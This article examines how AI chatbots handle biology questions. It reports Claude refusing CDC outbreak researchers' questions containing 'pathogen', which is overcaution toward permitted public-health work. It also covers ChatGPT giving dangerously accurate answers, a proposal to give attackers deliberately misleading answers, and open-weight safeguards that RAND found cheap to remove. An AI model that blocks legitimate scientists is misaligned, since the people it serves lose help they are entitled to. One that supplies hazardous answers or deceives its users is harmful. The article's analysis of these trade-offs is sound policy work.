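Earlier in 2026, Claude's restrictions hindered the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as it tried to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. According to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), the model refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen", which is hard to avoid in work on infectious disease.

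Sanderford told the Times that Anthropic had set strict thresholds for refusing biological questions and accepted some unnecessary refusals in order to be cautious. By contrast, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI's executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers. Both approaches had problems, as the CDC lost help during an outbreak and some ChatGPT users got answers that experts considered dangerously accurate.

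Average refusal rates, such as those Anthropic publishes for its classifiers, can hide this problem. If one conversation in 10,000 were about dangerous pathogens and a filter blocked them all, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but the product would be useless to people who study those pathogens. A company has to measure refusals among biologists separately to see it.

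Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to try another route. But misleading answers would be worse than refusals for legitimate scientists. A CDC researcher may act on a false answer, but would know to look elsewhere after a refusal.

Strict refusals on a company's own chatbot also do not affect open-weight models, whose safeguards RAND found in 2026 to be cheap to remove. Esvelt proposes that companies withhold a wider range of biology from the public and share it only with approved users, much as Li, Pan and colleagues proposed for unlearned models in 2024. This could spare scientists many unnecessary refusals if approval is quick. An agency that has to apply after the first cases of an outbreak appear may get access too late.
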